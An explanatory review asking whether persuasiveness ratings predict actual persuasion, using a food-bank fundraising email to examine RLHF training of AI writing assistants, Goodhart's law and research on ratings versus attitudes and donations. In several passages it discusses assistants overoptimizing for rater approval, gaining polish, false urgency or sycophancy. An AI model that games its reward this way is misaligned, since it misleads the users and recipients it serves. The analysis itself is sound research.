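# Do Persuasiveness Ratings Predict Real Persuasion? AI-Written Messages and the Training of Writing Assistants

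## Who judges a persuasive message, and what counts as success

A persuasive message is a text that one person sends in the hope of changing what another person believes or does, such as a job application, a fundraising appeal, a complaint to a company or a campaign leaflet. Many people now write these messages with an AI writing assistant, a program built on a large language model that drafts text on request. Developers commonly train these assistants by having people compare drafts and say which they prefer. Training then makes the preferred kind of draft more common. But the people who judge a persuasive draft are usually not the people it is meant to persuade, so an assistant could get steadily better at pleasing the judges without getting any better at persuading readers. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and communication researchers were studying a version of it long before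 language models could write such messages.

Suppose the manager of a food bank asks an assistant for a fundraising email, reads four drafts, picks the one that seems best and sends it to the 10,000 people on the charity's mailing list.

### The people and the measures

The manager is the *user*, the person who asks for the message and sends it. Each of the 10,000 people on the list is a *recipient*, someone the manager hopes to persuade. A *rater* is anyone who scores a message for persuasiveness. The manager is a rater when choosing among the four drafts, and so is a worker whom the assistant's developer paid, perhaps a year earlier, to compare fundraising emails for unfamiliar charities. The manager could also show the drafts to twenty people from the mailing list and ask which one works best. Those twenty belong to the audience, but they would be reviewing the drafts without being asked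 for money.

These people read under different conditions. The manager knows the charity, cares how it comes across and reads every line. The paid worker also reads every line, as part of the job, but has no stake in the result. A recipient finds the email among thirty others, may have given last month, and may never open it. The three probably don't like the same things for the same reasons.

Responses to a message can be measured at four points. One is a *persuasiveness rating*, a score or preference based on how persuasive a message seems. Communication researchers call it perceived message effectiveness. Jongenelis, Drane and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale*, define it as the target audience's ratings of a message's likely persuasive impact, as distinct from actual effectiveness, which is the message's effect on attitudes,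 intentions or behaviour. A single rating can combine different kinds of judgment. In their questionnaire, drinkers report how far they agree that a message "motivates me to reduce the amount of alcohol I drink", which is a forecast of their own behaviour, and that it "is easy to understand", which is a judgment of the prose. Someone who picks the better of two drafts may be making either judgment, or neither.

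*Attitude change* is how much a message changes recipients' stated views, measured against a control group. The food bank could email a random 5,000 people on its list, but not the other 5,000, and then ask everyone how much the food bank deserves support. If the average answer is 6.3 out of 10 among those who got the email and 6.0 among those who did not, the email raised support by 0.3 points. Without the control group, the 6.3 would be nearly useless, because people on a charity's mailing list tend to like the charity already. Stated intentions to give also belong in this category, because they too are survey answers.

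An *outcome* is what the recipient does afterwards, and it includes both immediate action and lasting results. For the food bank, immediate action means clicking the link and giving. The fundraising agency M+R compiles results from many nonprofits every year. According to TrueSense's *What the 2026 M+R Benchmarks Reveal About Nonprofit Fundraising*, fundraising emails in 2025 had a click-through rate of 0.59 percent and a response rate of 0.05 percent, and raised $54 per thousand sent. The previous year's figures in M+R's *Benchmark Yourself* (2025) were similar, at 0.48 percent, 0.05 percent and $58. At the 2025 rates, the manager can expect about 59 clicks, five gifts and $540.

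The lasting result includes whether those five donors give again and whether everyone else stays on the list. TrueSense reports that 24 percent of people who first gave in 2024 gave again in 2025, so if all five are new donors, perhaps one will return. A draft can do well on one kind of outcome and badly on the other. For example, an email that invents a midnight deadline might bring in seven gifts instead of five but make forty people unsubscribe.

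Five gifts are also very little to learn from. Chance alone could easily move the count anywhere from one to ten between one mailing and the next. By the usual statistical standards, the charity would need roughly 860,000 recipients for each draft to distinguish a gift rate of 0.06 percent from one of 0.05 percent. A rater can give a judgment in a minute or two. This difference explains much of why developers train on ratings.

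### How developers train an assistant on preferences

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks the basic method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Next, they collect preference data by having people read two or more responses to the same request and mark the best one. They use these choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any text a single score for how good it is. Finally, the language model writes responses to many requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Reward signal* is the general term for the number that training tries to increase.

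The arithmetic inside a typical reward model is simple. If draft A has score r_A and draft B has score r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Two drafts with equal scores should each win half of their comparisons, and a draft that is one point ahead should win about 73 percent. Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no term for the rater's reasons. If raters tend to choose emails with a stirring last line, the model learns to score those emails higher, whether or not such lines have brought in donations. The purpose of the reward model is to score drafts that no human has read, and some of those drafts may look quite unlike anything the raters saw.

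Companies usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several for ChatGPT, including measures of whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Training can therefore directly use the opinion of someone like the food bank's manager, alongside that of the paid worker.

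A reward model can also be used for *best-of-n selection*, in which the assistant generates n drafts and keeps the one with the highest score. The manager did this by hand with four drafts. Lambert notes that best-of-n leaves the assistant's model unchanged. If developers then train the model on the winning drafts, the method is called rejection sampling, and successful versions have used 10 to 30 or more drafts per request. In reinforcement learning, most developers also subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts far from where it started. People therefore choose how strongly to optimize an assistant for reward.

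Lambert describes this training as relying on a proxy, because it assumes that what labellers reward in a controlled setting matches what users will later want. When someone asks for advice on sleeping better, the only gap to worry about is the one between labellers and users, because the answer only has to serve the user. The fundraising email also has to persuade its recipient, and training normally includes no feedback from recipients.

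### The argument against training on ratings

The general worry, which also applies to persuasive messages, is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating it and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

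Premise 1: Ratings and outcomes rank messages differently.

Premise 2: Some features that raise ratings do nothing for outcomes, or harm them.

Premise 3: Training on ratings amplifies those features.

Conclusion: Training on ratings diverges from real success.

Premise 1 requires only that ratings put messages in the right order. Raters can give nine out of ten to an email that will bring in five gifts, as long as the emails they score higher also bring in more. The two rankings probably won't match exactly, so researchers need to measure how far apart they are. The cause of the mismatch also matters. Some of it may be noise, such as a tired rater or a hasty click, which developers can average out by hiring more raters, but this won't remove a preference that the raters share and the recipients don't.

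Premise 2 concerns shared tastes of this kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) offers a hypothetical case in which longer answers tend to be better, but only because informative answers run longer. A reward model may then learn to favor length, and selecting for a high score will give longer answers that are no better. Similarly, a food bank email might run long because its writer had met one of the families and had something to tell. Padding another email to the same length would not make it as informative. A feature that raters like could also do harm. A rater may find it forceful to read that a $20 gift will end hunger on a whole street, while a regular donor may read the same line and trust the charity a little less.

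Premise 3 requires both a biased reward model and an assistant that can produce the feature in question. On the second requirement, the argument seems to me stronger than it first looks, because an assistant working from a two-line request has no family to describe.

A writing assistant can always supply polish, warmth, urgency and confidence, and training can increase these features most easily. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another problem, extremal Goodhart, in which optimization leaves the range where the measure and the goal were correlated. In ordinary drafts, one urgent sentence may well raise both ratings and donations, but we can't infer from this how an email with nine of them would do. Developers can limit these effects by penalizing drift from the original model, using other reward signals, or stopping training early, so Premise 3 could be true of one assistant and false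 of another.

### Shortfall and reversal

"Diverges from real success" could mean either a *shortfall* or a *reversal*. In a shortfall, training on ratings improves outcomes, but by less than training on outcomes would. In a reversal, training on ratings makes outcomes worse than they would be without it. Suppose the assistant's emails for the food bank bring in five gifts per 10,000 before either kind of training, and training on outcomes would raise this to eight. If training on ratings led to six gifts per 10,000, that would be a shortfall, while four would be a reversal.

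Imperfect agreement between ratings and outcomes is enough to support a shortfall, but not by itself a reversal. Suppose that both follow bell curves across drafts, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. Picking the best of four drafts by outcome would, on average, give a draft about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean outcome, while picking by rating would give one about 0.51 above. Under these assumptions, the average gain from picking by rating always equals the correlation multiplied by the gain from picking by outcome, so even a weak positive correlation leaves the manager better off on average than choosing at random.

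Results can be worse in less tidy cases. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, M = G + ξ, and examine the options with the highest M. If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. If the goal has an upper limit and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves for a while and then stays flat as the measure keeps rising. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further optimization is useless. A strong Goodhart's law, where further optimization is harmful, can arise when the discrepancy has a thicker tail than the goal, so that a few options score far above their true worth. For the food bank, the risk depends on whether there are emails that raters greatly overrate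 and whether training produces them.

The strong law is similar to a reversal but is a weaker condition. An assistant might bring in five gifts per 10,000 at the start of training, rise to seven, and then fall to six as training continues. The further training has done harm, but the assistant still does better than it did at the start.

Researchers can test for a shortfall directly by sending recipients messages from three versions of an assistant (one without the extra training, one trained on ratings and one trained on outcomes) and comparing what the recipients do. Indirect evidence can partly support the claim, but it would have to show both that ratings rank drafts imperfectly and that the drafts differ in their outcomes. If all four of the manager's drafts would bring in five gifts, the choice among them doesn't affect the number of gifts.

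To show a reversal, researchers would need to compare the assistant before and after training on ratings and find that randomly chosen recipients respond worse to the messages written after training. Showing that one highly rated feature puts recipients off would not be enough, because the same training may also make emails clearer and better organized, and those gains could outweigh the harm. The answer may also depend on whether researchers count immediate or lasting results. For example, a trained assistant could bring the food bank more gifts this month but fewer returning donors next year.

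## Whether ratings pick out the messages that persuade

Premise 1 is that ratings and outcomes rank messages differently. Researchers have tested it mainly on public campaigns, which face the food bank manager's problem on a larger scale. A health agency with thirty draft messages about smoking may be able to afford to run only three, so it asks some smokers how persuasive each draft seems and runs the three with the highest average scores. Researchers call this *pretesting*, and it works much like best-of-n selection with people in place of the reward model.

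Most of these studies compare ratings with attitudes or stated intentions, which are easier to measure than behavior such as quitting or giving. They therefore don't show whether ratings predict what people do.

### Two results that seem to conflict

Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 estimates of the correlation between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitudes on its subject. The average was .41, somewhat higher than the raw correlations because they had corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. That is still a respectable correlation in social science, and they concluded that it showed the value of ratings in planning campaigns.

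Eleven years later Daniel O'Keefe, a communication researcher at Northwestern University, asked, as a campaign planner would, whether the higher-rated of two messages also persuades more. O'Keefe collected 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had measured both ratings and actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58 percent of the pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. O'Keefe also compared the messages' rankings by rating and by actual persuasion within each of 35 studies, and found an average correlation of −.05, effectively zero.

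The 58 percent is less precise than it sounds. If the pairs were independent of one another, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 66 percent, and pairs from the same study are not fully independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It helps to turn these percentages into correlations. If the messages' ratings and effects both follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the higher-rated of two messages is also the more persuasive one with probability

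1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A success rate of 58 percent then corresponds to a correlation of about .25, at which a manager picking the best of four drafts by rating would get a quarter of the available gain. The interval from 50 to 66 percent corresponds to correlations from zero to nearly .5. The average correlation of −.05 is also inconclusive, because a study with only two messages can yield only +1 or −1. O'Keefe's data are therefore compatible with ratings being either useless or moderately useful for choosing between messages, but the data would be very surprising if ratings and effects ranked messages in nearly the same order.

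### Why both results can be true

The .41 and the 58 percent measure different things. Dillard, Weber and Vail averaged *individual-level correlations*, which measure how closely people's ratings of a message are related to how much they end up agreeing with it. A campaign planner needs the *message-level correlation*, which measures how closely the ranking of messages by average rating matches their ranking by average effect.

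O'Keefe later invented a small data set to show how much ratings and actual persuasion can differ. In it, twelve people each see one of three messages. Each person has a rating for how persuasive the message seemed and a score for how much it persuaded them.

| Message | The four people's scores (rating, persuasion) | Average rating | Average persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (52, 48), (62, 58), (72, 68), (82, 78) | 67 | 63 |
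| B | (50, 50), (60, 60), (70, 70), (80, 80) | 65 | 65 |
| C | (48, 52), (58, 62), (68, 72), (78, 82) | 63 | 67 |

Among people who saw the same message, those who rated it ten points higher were also persuaded ten points more. Across all twelve people, the individual-level correlation is .96. But the messages rank A, B, C by rating and C, B, A by persuasion, so the message-level correlation is −1. An agency that relied on the .96 and ran the top-rated message would run the least persuasive of the three.

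The arithmetic shows how this happens. A correlation compares the variation that two measures share with the variation they have in total. Here, differences among people who saw the same message contribute 1,500 to both the shared and the total variation. Differences between the messages add 32 to the total but subtract 32 from the shared part, because they run in opposite directions. The correlation is therefore

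(1,500 − 32) / (1,500 + 32) = 0.96.

The people differ from one another so much more than the messages do that completely reversing the message ranking barely changes the correlation among individuals. Real data may look different, and a correlation of .96 among individuals could also occur when the two message rankings match perfectly. A planner can't tell which case applies from the individual-level correlation alone.

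O'Keefe suggests that researchers regularly find positive correlations among individuals because ratings may reflect the rater more than the message. Suppose a smoker who has already set a date for quitting thinks an advertisement makes a good case, while a smoker with no wish to quit finds it silly. If only the first has quit six months later, ratings will correlate with quitting even if the advertisement influenced neither of them. Several findings fit this account. For instance, people who have had the HPV vaccine rate messages promoting it more highly than people who have not, and nonsmokers rate antismoking messages more highly than smokers do.

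This point applies especially to how developers train writing assistants. When one person compares two drafts of the food bank's email, that person's general warmth towards the food bank favours both drafts equally and cancels out. This is sensible because the developer wants to learn about the drafts, not the raters, but it also removes the part of a rating that may account for much of the .41. Only a preference between drafts remains, and the relevant evidence for that is the 58 percent.

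### The case for ratings

O'Keefe's review drew three commentaries in 2018. Joseph Cappella defended ratings as a reliable, valid and efficient measure of persuasiveness. Seth Noar and colleagues stressed how much the reviewed studies differed in their designs and in the questions raters answered, and called for more research. These differences seem a fair reason not to read too much into one average, since 58 percent could combine results from some good questionnaires and some useless ones.

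Davis and Duke (2018) argued in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns* that the success of past campaigns reinforced the value of ratings in planning. A successful campaign is good evidence that its advertisements were better than none. To know whether the pretest helped, we would also need to know how the rejected advertisements would have done, and a campaign doesn't run those. If nearly all thirty of the health agency's drafts would have helped some smokers to quit, choosing three at random would also have produced a successful campaign.

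Noar and colleagues also pooled six studies that followed people over time after they saw tobacco education messages. Ratings predicted later intentions to quit, with an average correlation of .26, and actual attempts to change, with an average of .20. Because people rated the messages first, later quitting could not have influenced their ratings. But these are again correlations among individuals, and smokers who already planned to quit would produce them by rating any message highly and then trying to quit.

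A more promising defence is that finding a message persuasive helps to cause persuasion. If so, a draft that raises the average rating should, other things being equal, also persuade more people. Dillard, Shen and Vail (2007), in *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?*, compared the two causal directions in five studies. Two were surveys of about 200 people each on messages that use fear, two used a total of 13 public service announcements, and the fifth was an experiment with 119 people and two announcements. In all five, the data fitted a path from ratings to persuasion better than the reverse.

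That makes a positive message-level correlation more plausible, provided other things are equal. A joke in the food bank's email might raise its rating, and so help a little, but also distract readers from the request for money. A causal path within readers' minds doesn't show whether drafts that gain in one way tend to lose in another, because that depends on the drafts.

Ma, Gottfredson and colleagues (2024) ran the strongest study on this side, *Examining the longitudinal relationship between perceived and actual message effectiveness*. They randomly assigned 1,514 American adolescents to watch either control videos or vaping prevention advertisements from The Real Cost, a national campaign. The adolescents watched three videos at each of three visits over three weeks, and the researchers then measured how susceptible they were to vaping. The advertisements received higher ratings than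 the control videos at the first visit, and those who saw the advertisements were less susceptible to vaping at the end.

Because Ma and colleagues assigned the videos at random, individual viewers' readiness can't explain the difference between the two groups. The trial therefore does compare messages, but very coarsely. It shows that teenagers' ratings distinguish a professional campaign against vaping from a set of control videos. A developer needs ratings that distinguish one competent draft from another, but the trial did not rank the campaign's advertisements against each other. Some later researchers have treated the trial as stronger evidence than it is. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, a 2025 study of targeted advertising, measures persuasiveness by ratings and cites the trial as evidence against the critics, although the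 critics' objection was about ranking messages.

The trial does hint at what to ask raters. Ma and colleagues separated *effects perceptions* (whether a message could change the viewer's behaviour) from *message perceptions* (whether it is likely to hold attention and be understood). Effects perceptions statistically accounted for the whole impact of the advertisements on susceptibility (estimated indirect effect −.30), while the estimate for message perceptions was only −.04. A mailing-list member's answer to "would this email make you give?" may therefore be a better guide than a paid worker's answer to "which email is better?" But some of the advantage may again come from differences between viewers, since an adolescent with no interest in vaping will readily agree that an advertisement puts them off it.

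*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors early in the COVID-19 pandemic* comes closer to the way a developer uses ratings. In two pretests, people rated many short messages, and several scored significantly higher than a standard public health message. The researchers then tested four of the candidates in an experiment where different people saw different messages. All four increased people's intentions to follow the health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but across three studies none consistently beat the standard message. One that appealed to reciprocity seemed to have an advantage at first, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test under nearly identical conditions about two weeks later.

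Choosing messages by rating did no visible harm here, but the messages that raters thought more persuasive did not reliably persuade readers more than the text a health department would have used anyway. Four messages are too few to support a general rule, but the experiment did include the comparison missing from the argument about successful campaigns.

Average ratings also depend on who the raters are and what they are asked, though a developer can manage this problem more easily. *Interpreting Perceived Effectiveness* describes a study in which 195 people viewed messages recommending colorectal cancer screening. People under 50, who were outside the target audience, gave lower ratings, and ratings rose as the reference point for the judgment became more abstract. If every draft goes to the same raters with the same question, such a shift moves all the scores together and doesn't change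 their order. But if a developer combines scores from different groups, a draft rated by paid workers could lose to a weaker one rated by donors.

### How much there is to detect

Even a perceptive rater will struggle to pick out the more persuasive message if the messages hardly differ in their effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 writing choices, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress the gains from acting or the losses from not acting. For each choice, they calculated the average difference in persuasiveness between the two kinds of message, expressed as a correlation r. The median across the 30 choices was about .10.

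An r of .10 is equivalent to a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If stories beat plain arguments by this much, a random reader of a story would hold a more favourable attitude than a random reader of an argument about 56 percent of the time.

O'Keefe and Hoeken warn against concluding from this that persuasive messages are weak. They left out studies that compared a message with no message, so their figures measure only the difference between two messages. The difference between two fundraising emails would be small if both were excellent or both were useless.

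Results also varied widely around the averages. For each choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95 percent *prediction interval*, the range in which the result of the next similar study would probably fall. A confidence interval, by contrast, shows only how precisely we know the average. The prediction intervals typically included both positive and negative values, so the form that did better on average may well do worse the next time someone uses it. This was still true when they compared the forms only under particular conditions, such as with a certain type of audience or topic.

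These findings imply that if the manager's four drafts differ only in whether they tell a story or stress a loss, choosing the wrong one will usually make little difference. Training on ratings would then be only slightly worse than training on outcomes, because even training on outcomes would not help much. The larger obstacle is that a reward model is trained to find features that make drafts better in general, and the effects of these features seem to change from one case to the next. Training on real donations would not remove that difficulty, but it would at least keep the assistant from learning preferences that only the raters hold.

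Small differences between messages also make it harder to measure how accurate raters are. Suppose one message leaves attitudes a tenth of a standard deviation more favourable than another, and researchers test each on 100 people. The weaker message will look better by chance in about a quarter of such experiments, so a perfect rater would appear to be right only 76 percent of the time. Raters seemed to get 42 percent of pairs wrong in O'Keefe's review, but in some of those pairs the weaker message probably did better by chance. Raters may therefore be somewhat more accurate than the 58 percent suggests, but if so, the differences they are detecting must be correspondingly small.

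### Forecasts by experts

Political professionals may be no better than ordinary raters at recognizing persuasive messages, despite their experience, so hiring them might not give a developer better training data. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 172 messages on 21 political issues, taken from sources such as voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) gives an example from the Marijuana Policy Project, which cited a Gallup poll showing that 66 percent of Americans supported legal marijuana.

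To measure the messages' effects, the researchers randomly assigned 23,167 people to read messages on three issues or to read none, and asked everyone for their opinions afterward, which produced 67,215 observations. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict how effective the messages would be. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organizations, and 91 percent said they were directly involved in developing messages.

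Both groups did barely better than chance. Members of the public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, but after Broockman and colleagues adjusted for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Neither long experience nor expertise on the issue improved predictions. The experiment averaged fewer than 400 observations per message, even counting the control group, so errors in its own ranking of the messages must have lowered both groups' scores. But both groups were scored against the same ranking, so these errors can't explain why the practitioners did no better than the public.

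The forecasters also had an advantage over most of the people whose ratings train writing assistants, because the researchers asked the forecasters to predict how messages would affect other people. A rater choosing the better of two drafts may be thinking only about the prose.

*Politicizing mask-wearing* reports better results for experts. It asked 1,034 academics, behavioural science practitioners and laypeople to predict how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats, compared with a baseline message. Their predictions correlated with the actual results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the laypeople, though all the groups overestimated the effects. The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because a forecaster can be more accurate simply by expecting small effects, which doesn't help in choosing between drafts. Seven messages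 also give little information about how well people can rank messages.

Experts may differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions* (Chu, Voelkel and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts of attempts to strengthen democratic attitudes in the United States. Academics were better at recognizing interventions that would not work, and practitioners were better at recognizing those that would. A developer could use the academics' skill to remove drafts unlikely to persuade. The practitioners' higher sensitivity is harder to interpret, because a person who expects every intervention to work will also score high on it.

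All these forecasters judged messages that other people had written for a general audience. The food bank's manager, by contrast, may know that many people on the list have volunteered at the warehouse. That kind of knowledge could help a user choose among drafts better than a consultant would. But the manager also knows what the email is supposed to mean, and so may not notice that it would confuse a newcomer. The studies of political and health messages don't show which of these matters more, because none of them tested how well writers predict their own readers' responses.

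Campaigns that can afford it have started to test messages instead of relying on judgment. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020. The campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people, or roughly 800 people per advertisement. A charity sending one email has no budget for such tests, so a cheap and accurate forecaster of which messages persuade would be valuable.

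### Forecasts by language models

A language model is an obvious candidate for such a forecaster, but a developer has to be clear about what it is forecasting. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes models that act as "digital twins" of particular smokers and predict how each would rate messages about quitting. On a five-point scale, the best versions predicted the exact rating 45 to 49 percent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers also had the models pick out the most promising messages, and compared their picks with those of an "oracle" consisting of the actual human ratings. A perfect digital twin would therefore give a developer an unlimited supply of ratings at almost no cost, but those ratings would still reflect the raters' shared preferences.

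Forecasting effects is a different task from rating messages. In an early study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond in each condition, and used the differences between conditions as the predicted effects. The predictions correlated at .85 with 476 measured effects, which equalled or surpassed the accuracy of human forecasters.

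This figure needs the same caution as the .41 because it also depends on the unit of analysis. The 476 effects come from experiments on many different subjects, and some experiments produce much larger effects than others. A model's predictions could correlate highly with the effects just by separating these experiments from the rest, even if they didn't show which of two similar messages in the same experiment works better. The team later added 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many interventions side by side and are therefore more like a choice among drafts. The correlations there were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also consistently predicted larger effects than the experiments had found.

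Newer models make smaller errors. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans for economics studies and asked them to predict the results. The findings all came out after the models' training data ended, so the models could not simply remember them. On 862 questions from 21 papers, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always guessing the average effect from the other papers. Astra's average squared error on the same questions was 0.021, compared with 0.030 for the older GPT-5.1.

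An error of 0.053 is small compared with the typical difference between two kinds of message, which is a fifth of a standard deviation, so models may not share the practitioners' limitations. But Vivalt compared the models with simple rules, not with human forecasters. The studies also covered economic interventions in general and did not ask a model to rank several versions of one text.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, give a reason to test directly whether models can estimate how much an intervention changes people's answers. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had received one of 11 climate change interventions or a control condition. Three small, dated models simulated each person's answers, with an average error only 1.07 times that of simple regressions fitted to human data. But when Li and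 Ji used the simulations to estimate the interventions' effects, the errors were 2.10 times as large as the regressions'.

They then chose the prompt that made the simulated people most lifelike, as a developer without experimental results would naturally do. In eight of nine combinations of model and outcome, this prompt made the estimated effects less accurate. For one model, the error in the estimated effect on environmental action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 percentage points.

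Li and Ji also rewrote some of the interventions so that they argued in the opposite direction. The models mostly predicted, sensibly, that these versions would be less persuasive on beliefs and support for climate policies, but their predictions of what people would do showed no consistent pattern. The correlation between belief in climate change and taking action was only .11 in the human data but .39 in the simulated data, and one of the prompts raised it to .75. The models' predictions seem to rest on the assumption that people who are convinced will act, so a food bank that relied on them might choose the email that wins the most sympathy without bringing in any more gifts.

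## AI-written against human-written messages: how the result depends on the measure

Many researchers have compared persuasive messages written by language models with messages written by people. Some of these comparisons bear on Premise 1 because the researchers measured attitudes or donations as well as ratings. If readers rate the AI's messages higher and also give more money after reading them, ratings and donations both favor the AI. These comparisons don't directly test the argument against training on ratings, because that would mean comparing one assistant's messages before and after the training.

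This is an easier test than the food bank manager's, because AI and human writing differ in many ways at once, whereas four drafts from one assistant may be nearly alike. Ratings could therefore pass this test and still be of little help in choosing a draft.

### From ratings to attitudes

Early studies often measured ratings alone. *Working With AI to Persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared pro-vaccination messages written by GPT-3, a model now many generations out of date, with human-written ones. As Dönmez and Falenska (2025) summarize the result in *I understand your perspective*, readers often found the AI's messages more persuasive, except when they were labeled as AI-written.

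The AI's advantage largely disappears when studies measure attitudes. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the vaccination study with six others, most of which measured attitudes. The seven studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 comparisons, with models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the AI messages were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). If that average is right, a random reader of an AI message would end up more persuaded than a random reader of a human one about 50.6 percent of the time.

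The 12 results varied a lot around the average, and about three quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the comparisons, not chance. Hölbling and colleagues tested three possible causes: the choice of AI model, the subject, and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message. None made a significant difference on its own, but a statistical model that included all three explained 82 percent of the variation between studies. In that model, results were more favourable to the AI in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation, and more favourable on health topics than on politics.

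Hölbling and colleagues warn that this statistical model may be overfitted, and their list of studies supports this. The 12 comparisons include only seven different combinations of model family, format and subject. The statistical model has six adjustable numbers, which can usually be set to come close to the averages of seven groups, whatever caused the differences. The factors also overlap. For example, every comparison with Claude was a conversation, and every comparison with GPT-3 was a single message.

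The combined model also doesn't account for what each study measured, which may explain its odd result that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. The only GPT-3 messages about health came from Karinshak and colleagues, who measured ratings. The model's estimates imply that these messages beat the human-written ones by about 0.17 standard deviations. The only single messages by GPT-4 were health stories, in a study that measured support for policies and stated intentions, and the estimates imply that they lost by about 0.05. It seems unlikely that GPT-3 was the better writer. AI messages may instead do better on ratings than on attitudes, though two studies with different material can't establish that.

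### Ratings and donations for the same messages

Collecting both measures for the same messages is more informative. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg did this in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), in two experiments with about 650 Americans each. Every participant saw six social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people the other three, all within 280 characters. Participants could keep a $0.10 bonus or divide any part of it among the charities. They also rated each post on three seven-point scales, including how much it made them want to donate.

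In Study 1, the human writers were 16 students trained in behavioural science. The AI's posts did better on both measures, averaging a rating of 5.09 against 4.84 and a share of the bonus of 14.2 percent against 12.7 percent. In Study 2, the human writers were 164 members of the public, who competed for $10 prizes for the posts that raised the most money. The AI's lead was larger on both measures, with average ratings of 4.81 against 4.46 and shares of 13.3 percent against 10.5 percent.

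Ratings and donations both favored the AI's appeals, and both showed a larger gap in Study 2. This is evidence against a sweeping version of Premise 1. It also bears on Premise 2, because the AI's posts had several features that raters might be expected to overvalue. They used longer words, a more positive tone and more moral language, and they were harder to read. Some of these features may have reduced donations, but if so, the posts' other qualities more than made up for it.

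However, the AI's advantage was much clearer in ratings than in donations. Authorship accounted for roughly 2 percent of the variation in ratings and 0.2 percent of the variation in donations. In Study 1, the average AI post collected 1.4 cents and the average human post 1.3 cents. People may divide ten cents haphazardly, which would hide part of a real difference, or the ratings may exaggerate how much better the AI's posts were.

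The low stakes also make it hard to apply these results to the food bank. About 90 percent of participants in Study 1 gave something, whereas the response rate to real fundraising emails is 0.05 percent. The money was a bonus from the researchers, and participants could gain only ten cents by keeping it all. They were also dividing a fixed sum among posts they could compare side by side, so giving more to one charity left less for the others. AI posts won a larger share of the bonus, but the experiments can't show whether they would increase total giving, because no participant saw a page of only AI posts.

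Caffier and colleagues also varied whom the posts addressed. Some were generic, some suited the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and some suited a quite different person. Here the two measures came apart in Study 2:

| Type of post | Average rating, AI posts | Average rating, human posts | Average share of bonus, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 | 4.40 | 11.1% |
| Personalized | 4.93 | 4.53 | 13.7% |
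| Personalized for someone else | 4.55 | 4.44 | 11.0% |

Personalized posts raised nearly a quarter more money than generic ones but received similar ratings. The average ratings were almost identical for AI posts, and the small difference for human posts was not significant. A developer who trained an assistant on these ratings would have had no reason to teach it to personalize. Raters did give lower scores to AI posts tailored to the wrong person, although posts of this type overall raised about as much as generic ones.

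Premise 1 predicts this kind of disagreement, but it appeared in only one of the two experiments. In Study 1, personalized posts raised no more than generic ones, and posts for the wrong person did badly on both measures. Caffier and colleagues suggest that personalization worked better in Study 2 because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since the AI posts were the same in both experiments.

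Ratings and donations correlated at .34 in Study 1 and .38 in Study 2. These correlations are calculated across every pairing of a person with a post, not at the message level. In Study 1, more religious participants tended both to rate posts higher (a correlation of .29) and to give more (.20). That would produce a positive correlation between ratings and donations even if all the posts were equally good.

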